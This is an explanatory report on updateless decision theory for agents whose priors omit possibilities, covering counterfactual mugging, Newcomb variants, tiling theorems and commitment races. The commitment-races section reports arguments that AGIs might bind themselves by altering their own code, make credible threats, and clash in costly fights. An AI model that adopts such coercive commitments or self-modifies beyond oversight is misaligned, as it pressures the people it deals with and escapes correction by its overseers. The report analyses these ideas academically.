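# Updateless Decision Theory for Agents with Limited Awareness

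## What are updateless policies and limited awareness?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the world. On the usual account, the agent starts with a prior (the probabilities it assigns before some piece of evidence arrives), revises those probabilities as it learns, and takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has learned. Such an agent is called updateful. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every situation it might face. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and follows it even after learning which situation it is in.

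Updateless decision theory took shape in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum. The usual arguments for it assume a prior that covers every possibility that matters, which no real person or machine has. Since the late 1980s, economists and computer scientists have studied agents who fail to conceive of some possibilities, and philosophers have more recently joined them. Both lines of work apply to an agent that commits to making choices based on a prior and then discovers that the prior omits a relevant possibility.

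### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of updateless choice comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that predicts people's choices reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking. (Nesov's own version swaps the sides of the coin and offers $10,000.)

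Once the coin has landed, paying looks pointless. The agent loses $100 and gets nothing in return, since Nesov stipulates that Omega will never come back. Before the toss, the two outcomes are equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth (0.5 × −$100) + (0.5 × $1,000) = $450, while a policy of refusing is worth $0. An agent who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit a large sum unless she paid. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. She must therefore decide whether to act as she would have committed to act, even though she never made the commitment.

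A reader commenting on Nesov's post added a second being, No-mega, who asks for nothing. No-mega predicts what a person would do if Omega asked for the $100, and rewards those who would refuse. Suppose that the agent will meet No-mega with probability p, and Omega with his coin otherwise, and that No-mega's reward is also $1,000. The policy of paying Omega then has an expected value of $450 × (1 − p), and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $1,000 × p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. An agent that judges policies by its prior therefore needs the right beings in that prior, with roughly the right probabilities.

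### The updateless rule

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, write the rule as a sum. For each policy σ, compute

U(σ) = Σₒ p(σ → o) × u(o)

and follow the policy with the highest total. Here o runs over the possible outcomes, u(o) is the utility of an outcome, and p(σ → o) is the probability of that outcome supposing that the agent follows σ. The probabilities belong to time 0, the point whose epistemic perspective the agent uses to judge its policies. In the mugging only one situation calls for a choice, so there are two policies to compare. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, "pay if asked" scores 450 and "refuse if asked" scores 0. An updateful agent that has seen heads does a different sum. It has struck out the tails branch, and compares −100 with 0.

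Updateless agents can still respond to evidence. A policy can prescribe carrying an umbrella when it rains and not when it is dry, and Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives a case where updateless choice reproduces ordinary learning. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red and earns a score that rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score, judged before any draws, is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that updated after every draw would state the same probabilities. The two methods agree because the agent's answer after one sequence of draws has no effect on its score after another. They disagree in the mugging, where what the agent would do on heads determines what it receives on tails.

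Decision theorists have long disagreed about what it means to suppose that one follows a policy, and so about how to interpret the arrow in p(σ → o). Evidential decision theory treats one's choice as evidence, so p(σ → o) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the policy. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice by what it would cause, so it sets the policy directly, as an experimenter would, and holds fixed everything that the policy does not physically influence. Functional decision theory also sets the policy directly, but treats it as the output of a computation, so anything else that runs the same computation changes too.

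MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, keep this dispute apart from the choice between updateful and updateless. Three readings of "supposing" and two attitudes to evidence make six theories, which they compare on three problems:

- **Newcomb's problem.** A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor, right in 99% of past cases, foresaw that the agent would take the opaque box alone, and otherwise nothing. The agent may take the opaque box or both.
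- **Transparent Newcomb.** The agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put in the million if it foresaw that the agent, on seeing the million there, would leave the $1,000 behind.
- **Twin prisoner's dilemma.** The agent plays against a copy of its own program. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
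|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateful causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

Transparent Newcomb separates updateful theories from updateless ones, however they interpret "supposing". An updateful agent that sees the million has no reason to leave the $1,000, but the predictor usually predicts this, so the agent usually finds the large box empty. MacDermott and colleagues put its average winnings at $11,000, against $990,010 for an agent that has committed to taking one box if the million is there. In the twin dilemma, the choice depends on causation instead. A causal theorist defects even when updateless, because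 her policy has no physical influence on the copy's.

An updateless theory has the agent compare whole policies without conditioning on what it has observed. An agent that compared policies but took the million it sees as given would still take both boxes. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure. According to LessWrong's reference entry *updateless decision theory*, an agent following causal or evidential decision theory in its usual updateful form refuses to pay Omega, though it would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand.

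Macé and colleagues use "updatelessness" to mean a mode of planning, and "updateless decision theory" (UDT) to mean one theory that uses it. UDT goes back to Dai's post of August 2009. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* lists that post as the first description of the theory, though Dai had not yet named it.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S, which receives an input X, consisting of everything it remembers and perceives, and must return an output Y. The physical world is a program that runs S, and since S cannot be sure which program that is, it has preferences over a list of programs. For each possible output, S estimates how all the programs would run if it gave that output on X, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. S never updates explicitly. A program that never gives X to S, and does not otherwise depend on S's output on X,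 contributes the same amount to every option and so does not affect the choice.

Dai left open how to estimate such logical consequences without knowing all of mathematics, and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. An agent can be updateless without facing either of these large problems, as in the updateless causal and evidential theories, but it still needs a prior.

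### Uncertainty and unawareness

To be unaware of a possibility is not to conceive of it at all, as opposed to conceiving of it and being unsure. Macé and colleagues explain this with the example of a player who discovers a crucial rule midgame. Suppose a beginner at chess knows how the pieces move but has never heard of en passant, the rule that lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as though it had advanced only one. She may be uncertain whether her opponent will bring out a knight or a bishop, but she could put odds on it. She has no odds on an en passant capture because she has never thought of one. An agent's awareness state is the set of propositions it can currently conceive of, and awareness growth is the addition of propositions to that set. The beginner's awareness grows when her opponent takes the pawn and explains why this is legal.

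Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), define unawareness broadly. A person is aware of a possibility if and only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. A tournament chess player who knows the en passant rule but overlooks it with a minute left on the clock therefore counts as unaware of it for that move. At the other extreme are possibilities that hardly anyone at the time had thought of. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the effect of burning imported coal on the climate played no part in the decision. The choice was arguably right, but the people who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it.

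Awareness can grow by adding to the list of possibilities or by dividing the items already on it. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate both with a tenant who is deciding whether to buy a flat. At first she considers only two possibilities, that her rent will rise and that it will stay the same or fall. Then she realizes that her landlord might sell. A sale would rule out both possibilities, so she adds it to her list as a third, which they call expansion. Later she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, and she splits each possibility into one version with higher rates and one without, which they call refinement.

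### Why updating cannot fill the gap

The Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalization. After learning A, and nothing stronger, the agent's new probability for any proposition B should equal its old probability for B given A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero.

Let X be "the rent goes up" and Y "the rent stays the same or falls", and suppose the tenant gives X a probability of 0.6 and Y a probability of 0.4. Now she thinks of Z, "the landlord sells", which is incompatible with both. Since the probabilities of X and Y already sum to 1, she must give Z zero if she keeps them. Conditionalizing on evidence can't raise that probability. For any A with nonzero probability, P(Z and A) is zero, so P(Z and A) divided by P(A) is also zero. If she learns Z itself, say from a "sold" sign on the front door, conditionalization gives her no new probabilities, because it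 would require dividing by P(Z), which is zero.

The tenant's old prior assigned the sale no probability at all, not even zero, because Z was not among the propositions it covered. Someone who had considered a sale and dismissed it would assign it zero. Refinement raises the same problem without the zeros. The tenant must now divide her 0.6 for a higher rent between a world with higher interest rates and a world without, and her old prior doesn't determine how. Conditionalization redistributes probability within a fixed space of possibilities, whereas awareness growth changes the space, which is why Steele and Stefánsson find no guidance for such cases in traditional Bayesianism.

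The tenant needs a fresh assignment over her larger awareness state, perhaps 0.5 for X, 0.3 for Y and 0.2 for Z. She could not have reached it by conditionalizing, which never lowers a probability of one. So when Macé and colleagues write of an agent "revising" its prior, they mean that the agent specifies a new prior over propositions, some of which it had not conceived of before. A cautious tenant might have reserved a little probability for a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something she has not thought of. This avoids giving zero probability to everything she has not thought of, but until Z comes to mind she cannot say how much of the reserve belongs to it, or how good or bad a sale would be for her.

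An updateful agent that has made such a revision can simply act on its new probabilities. This is harder for an updateless agent, because it judges policies from the standpoint of time 0. For example, an agent that has considered Omega but not No-mega decides to pay, because the expected value is $450 for paying and $0 for refusing. The coin lands heads, Omega asks for the money, and only then does the agent think of No-mega and decide it should have assigned No-mega a probability of 40% all along. With that probability, the policy of paying was worth $270 and the policy of refusing $400. The agent hasn't updated on the coin flip in either calculation, yet it should hand over the $100 according to the prior it actually held at time 0 and keep it according to the prior it now thinks it should have held.

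The earlier an agent commits, the more likely gaps of this kind are, and an agent may commit very early in a commitment race, where each party gains by committing before the others. The updateless rule as written takes the prior as given, so it does not determine which prior the agent should follow when its original one left out something that matters. The agent could keep to its original plan. Macé and colleagues instead propose open-minded updatelessness, on which the agent follows the policy it should have chosen at time 0 had it been aware of what it is aware of now.

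## Why would an agent follow the policy its prior favours?

An agent who has seen Omega's coin land heads knows that paying will cost her $100 and bring her nothing, so she needs a reason to decide by her earlier, less informed probabilities. Defenders of updateless choice offer three reasons: paying was the best policy as judged from time 0, an updateful agent would want to bind herself to it in advance, and agents who keep to such policies do better in environments that contain predictors.

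### Ex ante optimality

The shortest of these arguments has two premises:

1. An agent should act on the policy with the highest expected utility as judged from time 0.
2. As judged from time 0, the policy of paying Omega is worth $450 and the policy of refusing is worth $0.
3. The agent should therefore pay, even after seeing heads.

An updateful agent accepts the second premise but rejects the first, because she sees no reason to keep judging from time 0 once she knows more.

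Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, show where updateless and updateful choice part ways. They split the expected utility of a policy σ according to the observations e that the agent might make:

E(u | σ) = Σₑ p(e | σ) × E(u | σ, e)

If the agent's response to each observation affects only the term for that observation, as with Dai's urn, the two kinds of agent act alike. In the mugging, however, being ready to pay on heads raises the tails term from $0 to $500. Under the first premise, the agent must therefore count such effects at their prior probability, even in a branch that she now knows did not happen.

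Many people think that benefits in such a branch no longer count. Demski supports this intuition with an example in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a LessWrong post of August 2024. Omega comes back every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 a week to an agent who would have kept paying after the actual result. Judged from the prior, the offer is as good in the hundredth week as in the first, but Demski suspects that by then many readers would feel foolish paying. Several commenters did not feel this way and would have kept paying. Demski conceded that the example only persuades those who already share the intuition.

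The disagreement may depend on what the agent values. Demski and colleagues suggest viewing updateless choice as utilitarianism applied to one's possible selves, in which the self who sees heads gives up a little so that the self who sees tails can gain a lot. Someone who cares only about the self she turns out to be has no such motive. Her values are indexical, meaning that they depend on who or where she is. For example, she may want money for herself and not for a counterpart elsewhere. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai observes that humans seem to have indexical values, but his theory's utility function leaves no room for them. The first premise is plausible for an agent without indexical values, but an agent who has them can reject it without making an arithmetic mistake.

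*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) sets the goal of formally describing how to find the best available policy for any preferences in any environment, and holds that such a description would fully characterize ideal decision-making. But an updateful agent could accept that a policy was the best available and still ask why she should follow it after learning something its author did not know.

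### Self-endorsement

A second argument tries to answer her from her own point of view:

1. Before the toss, an updateful agent would pay to bind herself to hand over the $100.
2. A decision theory is defective if, by its own standards, its followers would do better to follow another.
3. Updateful theories are therefore defective, and the agent should use the rule to which she would have bound herself.

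Binding turns a prospect worth $0 into one worth $450, so before the toss she should accept any fee below $450.

The second premise has a history in academic philosophy. Brian Skyrms described some decision rules as self-recommending in 1982, and Meacham (2010) made the idea precise in *Binding and Its Consequences*. A decision problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, her utilities and the acts open to her, and a comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem. A theory is self-recommending from a given standpoint if the strategies that describe how its followers act are among those it ranks highest.

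Some failures of this test are not caused by a flaw in the decision theory. For example, a person who knows that a coin landed heads, but expects to forget this before she can bet, would rather be someone who always bets on heads, only because her memory is unreliable. Meacham therefore restricts the test to agents who expect to update by conditionalization, keep the same utilities, and almost certainly follow the theory.

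Evidential and causal decision theory, in their usual updateful forms, still fail. An evidential agent takes both boxes in transparent Newcomb, though before looking she would expect more utility from being someone who always takes only the large box. Causal decision theory fails in Satan's Apple, a case that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on without end, all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. No single piece determines whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so she gains by accepting each one. She accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after the first hundred pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

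Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's situation rather than her decision theory. If she could bind herself, causal decision theory would let her commit to a finite number of pieces. Meacham calls the general claim the Binding Principle: a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects it because a problem in which the agent can bind herself is a different problem with more options, and a theory's success there doesn't excuse its failure in the original. He accepts that a result doesn't count against a theory if every theory would share it, but he goes on to show that a theory that avoids these results without binding is easy to construct.

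### Sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent is dynamically consistent if she never abandons a plan she has adopted. A naive updateful agent is inconsistent because she adopts the plan that looks best at the outset but recalculates at every step, so she plans to pay and then refuses. Writers sometimes strengthen the case against updateful agents by accusing them of this inconsistency, but the charge fits only the naive ones.

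A sophisticated chooser plans around what she will later do. In the mugging, she works backwards from the last choice and concludes, before the toss, that she would refuse to pay on seeing heads. She cannot count on herself to carry out a plan of paying, so she adopts the plan of refusing, worth $0, and keeps to it. Sylvester Kollin, a co-author of *Open-minded updatelessness*, has pointed out that such an agent is dynamically consistent and still refuses to pay. A demand for consistency therefore does not support updateless choice.

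This does not refute the self-endorsement argument, because the argument requires more than consistency. Suppose that, before the toss, someone offers the sophisticated chooser a contract that costs $50 and makes her forfeit $200 if she refuses Omega. On heads she would then compare −$100 with −$200 and pay. Signing has an expected value of $450 − $50 = $400, so she signs. She has followed her plan at every step, yet she has also paid to change what her own later reasoning would lead her to do. This may reveal a fault in her theory, or it may show only that the contract is a useful device. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne would say the latter.

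Edward McClennen proposed a third way of planning, resolute choice, in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out because she adopted it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains the difference in terms of game theory, treating the agent at each moment as a separate player. In sophisticated choice, these players do not cooperate, and each makes her best move given what the later ones will do. In resolute choice, the present and future selves cooperate. The agent's decision can then depend on parts of the decision tree she can no longer reach, as when someone on the heads branch pays because of what would have happened on tails.

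*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* identifies psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem for resolute choice. A sophisticated plan is credible because each self wants to do her part when her turn comes, whereas a resolute plan depends on a later self keeping to it when she would gain by breaking it.

### Commitments the agent never made

Resolute choice also needs a plan to be resolute about. Nesov's agent has none, because she first hears of the game after the coin has landed. Meacham's cohesive decision theory covers her as well. The agent performs the act picked out by the comprehensive strategy CS with the highest cohesive expected utility:

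CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

The sum runs over possible worlds wᵢ, ic stands for the agent's initial probabilities, and iu for her initial utilities. The colon marks where evidential and causal theorists insert their own readings of "supposing that she follows CS". The formula therefore has the same shape as the updateless rule, and it leads Nesov's agent to pay. It selects the acts she would have bound herself to if she could, and it requires no willpower, foresight or earlier promise.

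Meacham also gives a second version, which uses the agent's current utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial probabilities might have been. Both versions leave open what "initial" should mean. Using the beliefs an agent happened to have first seems arbitrary to him, and he prefers something like the beliefs she ought to have had with no evidence.

Several people had asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by her initial probabilities instead of her current ones. He replies that the question is hard to ask without assuming an answer. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by one's current probabilities, the critic has presupposed the updateful theory, and if it means following the cohesive theory, the agent is already doing what is reasonable. He would judge the theories by how well their verdicts fit our intuitions, and he admits that some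 of his own theory's verdicts are awkward. Under his theory, an evidential agent should pass up $1,000 in transparent Newcomb when she can see what both boxes hold. An alcoholic should also go to the bar, even if she believes that she will probably drink, because going and not drinking would be better than staying at home and the theory evaluates strategies as though she will keep to them.

Meacham's appeal to verdicts is a different argument from self-endorsement, and needs to be, because a wish to bind oneself from now on does not show that one should honour commitments one never made. Once Nesov's agent has seen heads, a commitment to pay is worth −$100 to her, so she has no reason to make it. An updateful agent who binds herself today will judge her future policies by today's probabilities, so she will pay in muggings whose coins have not yet landed but refuse in the one she already faces.

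The gap is even wider for a causal theorist. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. No binding can influence that prediction, so a causal agent takes both boxes even when she can bind herself. Self-endorsement therefore supports, at most, a kind of updatelessness whose time 0 is the moment the agent adopts it. This would cover someone who thought about such cases in general and adopted the rule before meeting any of them. To cover Nesov's agent, a defender must add the first premise of the ex ante argument, or something like it.

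### Performance against predictors

The remaining argument appeals to results:

1. Where others can predict what an agent will do, agents who keep to their ex ante optimal policies end up richer on average than updateful ones.
2. If a theory's followers predictably end up poorer than other people who face the same problem, that counts against the theory.
3. Predictable losses of this kind therefore count against updateful theories.

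Transparent Newcomb is one example. Meacham discusses another, from Arntzenius (2008). The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If an updateful evidential agent hears that she will win, she bets on the Red Sox because she prefers winning $2 to winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, she also bets on the Red Sox because she prefers losing $1 to losing $2. She can expect to win one bet and lose nine, for a net loss of $7. If she binds herself in advance to bet on the Yankees whatever she hears, she can expect a net gain of $7.

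The same advantage can arise without infallible beings. Demski and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, in which a threat to retaliate deters an attack. An updateful agent who has already been attacked would gain nothing from a costly retaliation, so others have no reason to believe her threat. An agent known to follow through on her policy can deter them and may never have to retaliate.

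Gibbard and Harper answer, as do other causal theorists, that a predictor who rewards irrational people will naturally make irrational people rich. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that causal theorists can hold their position consistently. It gives no reason to agree with them to anyone who sees wealth as a sign of choosing well. He thinks we can respond to the examples as a whole by either no longer judging theories by their followers' wealth or being dissatisfied with both evidential and causal decision theory.

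The argument is weaker for counterfactual mugging than for transparent Newcomb. In transparent Newcomb, someone committed to leaving the $1,000 usually finds the million in the large box and takes it. But in counterfactual mugging, among the people whose coin lands heads, those who pay Omega end up $100 poorer than those who refuse. The payers do better only if we pool heads with tails, and an updateful agent who has seen heads will say that the pooled comparison no longer concerns her. So here the second premise holds only if we judge policies from before the toss, which is what the ex ante argument was supposed to justify.

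The first premise also fails in some cases. MacDermott and colleagues note that updatelessness makes no difference when an agent plays a copy of herself in any normal-form game, because the players observe nothing before choosing. Updateful agents can also do better than updateless ones. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai considers a population in which most agents follow his theory or a similar one and a few are causal agents. They meet in random pairs for a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that 90% follow Dai's theory. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Dai's agents cooperate, because most of their partners reason as they do, and average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Because nobody can tell who is who, the causal agents can defect against cooperators, and they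 average (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 1) = 4.6. So how well an agent does by keeping to a policy depends on who else is present and what they can find out about her.

### Would an updateless agent keep its own rule?

If it is a defect of updateful theories that agents using them want to replace them, updateless theories should not have that defect. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski wrote that this was only a conjecture, since he knew of no tiling theorem for updateless decision theory. A property of an agent tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it over time. Seven months later, Demski and colleagues published preliminary versions of three such theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

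Their model fixes a set of possible observations and a set of actions for each. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to give particular responses to other observations. Every self-modification has a matching action that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot could pretend to take a soldering iron to its circuits. Any policy that includes self-modifications therefore has a counterpart with the same outward behaviour and no self-modifications, which they call the effective policy.

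The theorems concern two versions of Dai's theory. The first, UDT 1.0, chooses the best action for the observation at hand, while UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy in one step. The two can choose differently when an agent must coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 selects green for both presses, but a UDT 1.0 agent that expects to press red on the other occasion will press red on this one too.

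For UDT 1.1, the theorem needs only one assumption, Policy Fairness, which is that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. Any self-modifying policy then has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues do not find the two-line proof very satisfying, because an agent that makes every decision in one enormous calculation has no later decision-maker to trust, and no powerful agent could feasibly work that way. They want a result in which the agent trusts its later choices without being able to predict them.

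UDT 1.0 comes closer, since it makes each choice only when the observation arrives. A second theorem shows that it too never strictly prefers to modify itself, given Policy Fairness and the assumption that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of its actions, taken singly, also looks at least as good. This assumption rules out traps like the red button, but Demski and colleagues call it bold and unjustifiable, because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

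A third theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 from five narrower assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and it cannot force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and giving that response anyway.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions will result.
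- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the response which looks best for a second observation on its own also belongs to the best pair of responses.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* The agent expects at least as much from "whichever second response belongs to the best pair" as it would from the best pair spelled out in full.

By fairness, a self-modification is worth no more than the best pair of responses. Under the last three assumptions, the agent can expect to get that much by applying UDT 1.0 when each observation comes, so it gains nothing by self-modifying.

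Demski and colleagues admit that Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated and unreviewed follow-up, claims to weaken the assumption by allowing an error that averages out to zero as the agent learns. This result is worth pursuing but not yet established.

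Fine-Grained Fairness rules out an objection raised in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. One commenter argued that an updateless evidential agent would not choose an updateless successor, because the earlier and later decisions are evidence about different things. A human's choice to program an AI to take some action is evidence mostly about what other humans and evolved species will do. The AI's choice of the same action a thousand years later is evidence mostly about other superintelligences. The human may not want the AI to act on correlations that the human does not share. Demski replied that tiling always rests on assumptions, and that the useful question is when a theory tiles. The commenter agreed that assuming equal correlations would probably defeat the objection, but doubted that this assumption generally holds in practice.

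The theorems therefore replace the 2024 conjecture with a conditional answer. If these assumptions hold, an updateless agent has no reason, judging by its own prior, to prefer another rule.

### Possibilities missing from the prior

Each justification depends on that prior in a different way. In the ex ante argument, the $450 is a sum over the outcomes that the agent has considered. If she has never thought of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, then "best as judged from time 0" means best given an incomplete list of possibilities. Demski says in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that updatelessness is optimal in every case where updatefulness is, and in some other cases too, "if you trust the prior". He worries that a broad prior contains too many strange possibilities for an updateless agent to learn from experience. An agent who discovers No-mega has the opposite reason to distrust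 her prior, because it contained too few possibilities.

Self-endorsement relies on the prior when the agent decides how much she would pay to bind herself. She would pay up to $450 before the toss only if she thinks her list of possibilities is complete, or assumes that any missing possibilities would not change the answer. Meacham's test of self-recommendation applies only to agents who expect to update by conditionalization. An agent who expects to think of new possibilities does not expect to update this way, because conditionalization cannot introduce them. Her theory may therefore fail to recommend itself without being flawed, as may the theory of someone who expects to forget.

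The tiling theorems have the same limit, since the model fixes every observation and action in advance. Demski and colleagues find a related difficulty with agents that have not finished thinking. Such an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the commitments it would have made based on them are basically arbitrary. The agent also cannot easily plan a response to every later state of belief, because a full description of those beliefs would be far larger than any proposition it now assigns a probability to. Demski and colleagues offer conjectures about how to fix this, but no theorem.

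How well an agent does depends on which predictors exist, including any she hasn't thought of. An agent who knows only of Omega will adopt the policy of paying, and No-mega will withhold the $1,000 from her because of it. She can also lose money because of what her prior includes. Meacham imagines a Newcomb problem in which the agent's initial probabilities already encode what is in the boxes. An evidential agent who is certain at time 0 that the large box is empty will take both boxes and leave with $1,000, even if she can bind herself, because under her prior no policy wins the million.

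## Would commitment pressure make an agent go updateless too early?

Since its prior may have gaps, an agent has good reason to think for a long time before it goes updateless, but competition gives it a reason to hurry. If others give way to whoever has already committed, a rival may commit first while the agent is still thinking. The agent may then estimate that committing early is best, but it will underestimate the risk if it has failed to conceive of some dangerous kind of opponent. The pressure is strong only when others can foresee the agent's policy, believe the agent will keep to it, and adapt to it.

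### The commitment races problem

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, gave the problem its usual statement, though he notes that people had been thinking about it since 2009. His argument concerns consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care how its present options came about. If a rival has made one of them worse by threatening it, the agent simply picks the best of what remains. The argument then runs as follows:

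1. A consequentialist gives in to a credible threat when resisting would cost more, unless it cares enough about its reputation.
2. It also makes threats when it thinks the victim might give in and won't retaliate.
3. Between two consequentialists, the one that commits first can therefore control much of what the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash.
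4. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does, even if more thought would have led it to a better commitment.

Which agent counts as "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not on the clock. Suppose Bob and Carol have never met, but each can work out how the other reasons. Carol thinks about Bob and concludes that he will dare whatever she does, so her best response is to swerve. If Bob can foresee this reasoning, he has a strong reason to be the kind of driver who dares. If Carol had resolved to dare before thinking about Bob, he might have concluded that he had to swerve. Thinking about an opponent can therefore weaken an agent's bargaining position, because the agent will want to adapt to what it learns.

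Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once, because it settles an agent's response to every situation in its prior. A race that rewards early commitment therefore also rewards going updateless early. Macé and colleagues add that an agent known to be updateless has an advantage over an updateful one in such a race. They worry that the first artificial general intelligences might therefore commit before they have thought of, for example, some of the attitudes to fairness their bargaining partners could hold.

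Two agents that commit without knowing about each other can also make commitments that clash. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AGIs each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose they are dividing $100 and the second can use at most $50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, so each gets $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets $66.67 and the second $33.33. If the first asks for $66.67 and the second for $50, each believing its demand is fair, each will see the other as a bully and start a fight that neither wanted.

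One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee such an outcome. Kokotajlo replies that they would weigh the benefits of further thought, but that the wish to influence others would still make them commit sooner than is good for them collectively. He answers the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people by arguing that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, might find it easier to make a threat credible, and might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He hopes that an AGI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other bad arguments, and so be harmless, but he would not count on it.

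He says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is big. But he cites himself as an example of someone who tried to commit too soon. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to bind himself.

### Alice and the predictor

Macé and colleagues study a version of Chicken in which only one side can predict the other. A predictor moves first, either swerving or daring, and Alice sees its move before making her own. Alice does best, with a payoff of 0, if she dares after the predictor swerves. She gets −1 if she swerves after it dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. If both swerve, her payoff is between 0 and −1.

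Alice is aware of two types of predictor and doesn't know which one she faces. The normal predictor foresees her whole policy and makes the best response to it. It swerves if it foresees that she would dare even after seeing it dare, and otherwise it dares. The crazy predictor dares whatever her policy is. If p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, Alice's four policies compare as follows:

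| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | It swerves: 0 | Crash: −10 | −10p |
| Dare if it swerves, swerve if it dares | It dares: −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always swerve | It dares: −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swerve if it swerves, dare if it dares | It swerves: between 0 and −1 | Crash: −10 | Below −10p |

The last policy is never better than always daring, and the two middle ones are equally good. Alice therefore has to compare −10p, the value of always daring, with −1, the value of swerving whenever the predictor dares. She should commit to daring if p is below 1/10 and swerve whenever the predictor dares if p is above 1/10. For example, always daring is worth −0.5 when p is 5% and −2 when p is 20%.

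An updateful Alice never gets the better result. Once she has seen the predictor dare, she will lose 1 if she swerves and 10 if she dares, so she swerves. The normal predictor foresees this and dares, so she loses 1 against either type.

An updateless Alice whose p is 5% does better on average, but 5% of the time she faces the crazy predictor. When she sees it dare, she can infer that it is crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her policy and swerved, but she dares anyway and crashes. Judged from time 0, the gains in the 95% of cases where the predictor swerves outweigh these crashes. Whether they really do depends on her having the right value of p, which she fixed before the predictor moved.

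### The cost of waiting

So far Alice has only chosen what to commit to. In a race, she must also choose when to commit, and Macé and colleagues do not quantify that choice. The calculation below is original to this report. It keeps their payoffs but lets Alice think before committing.

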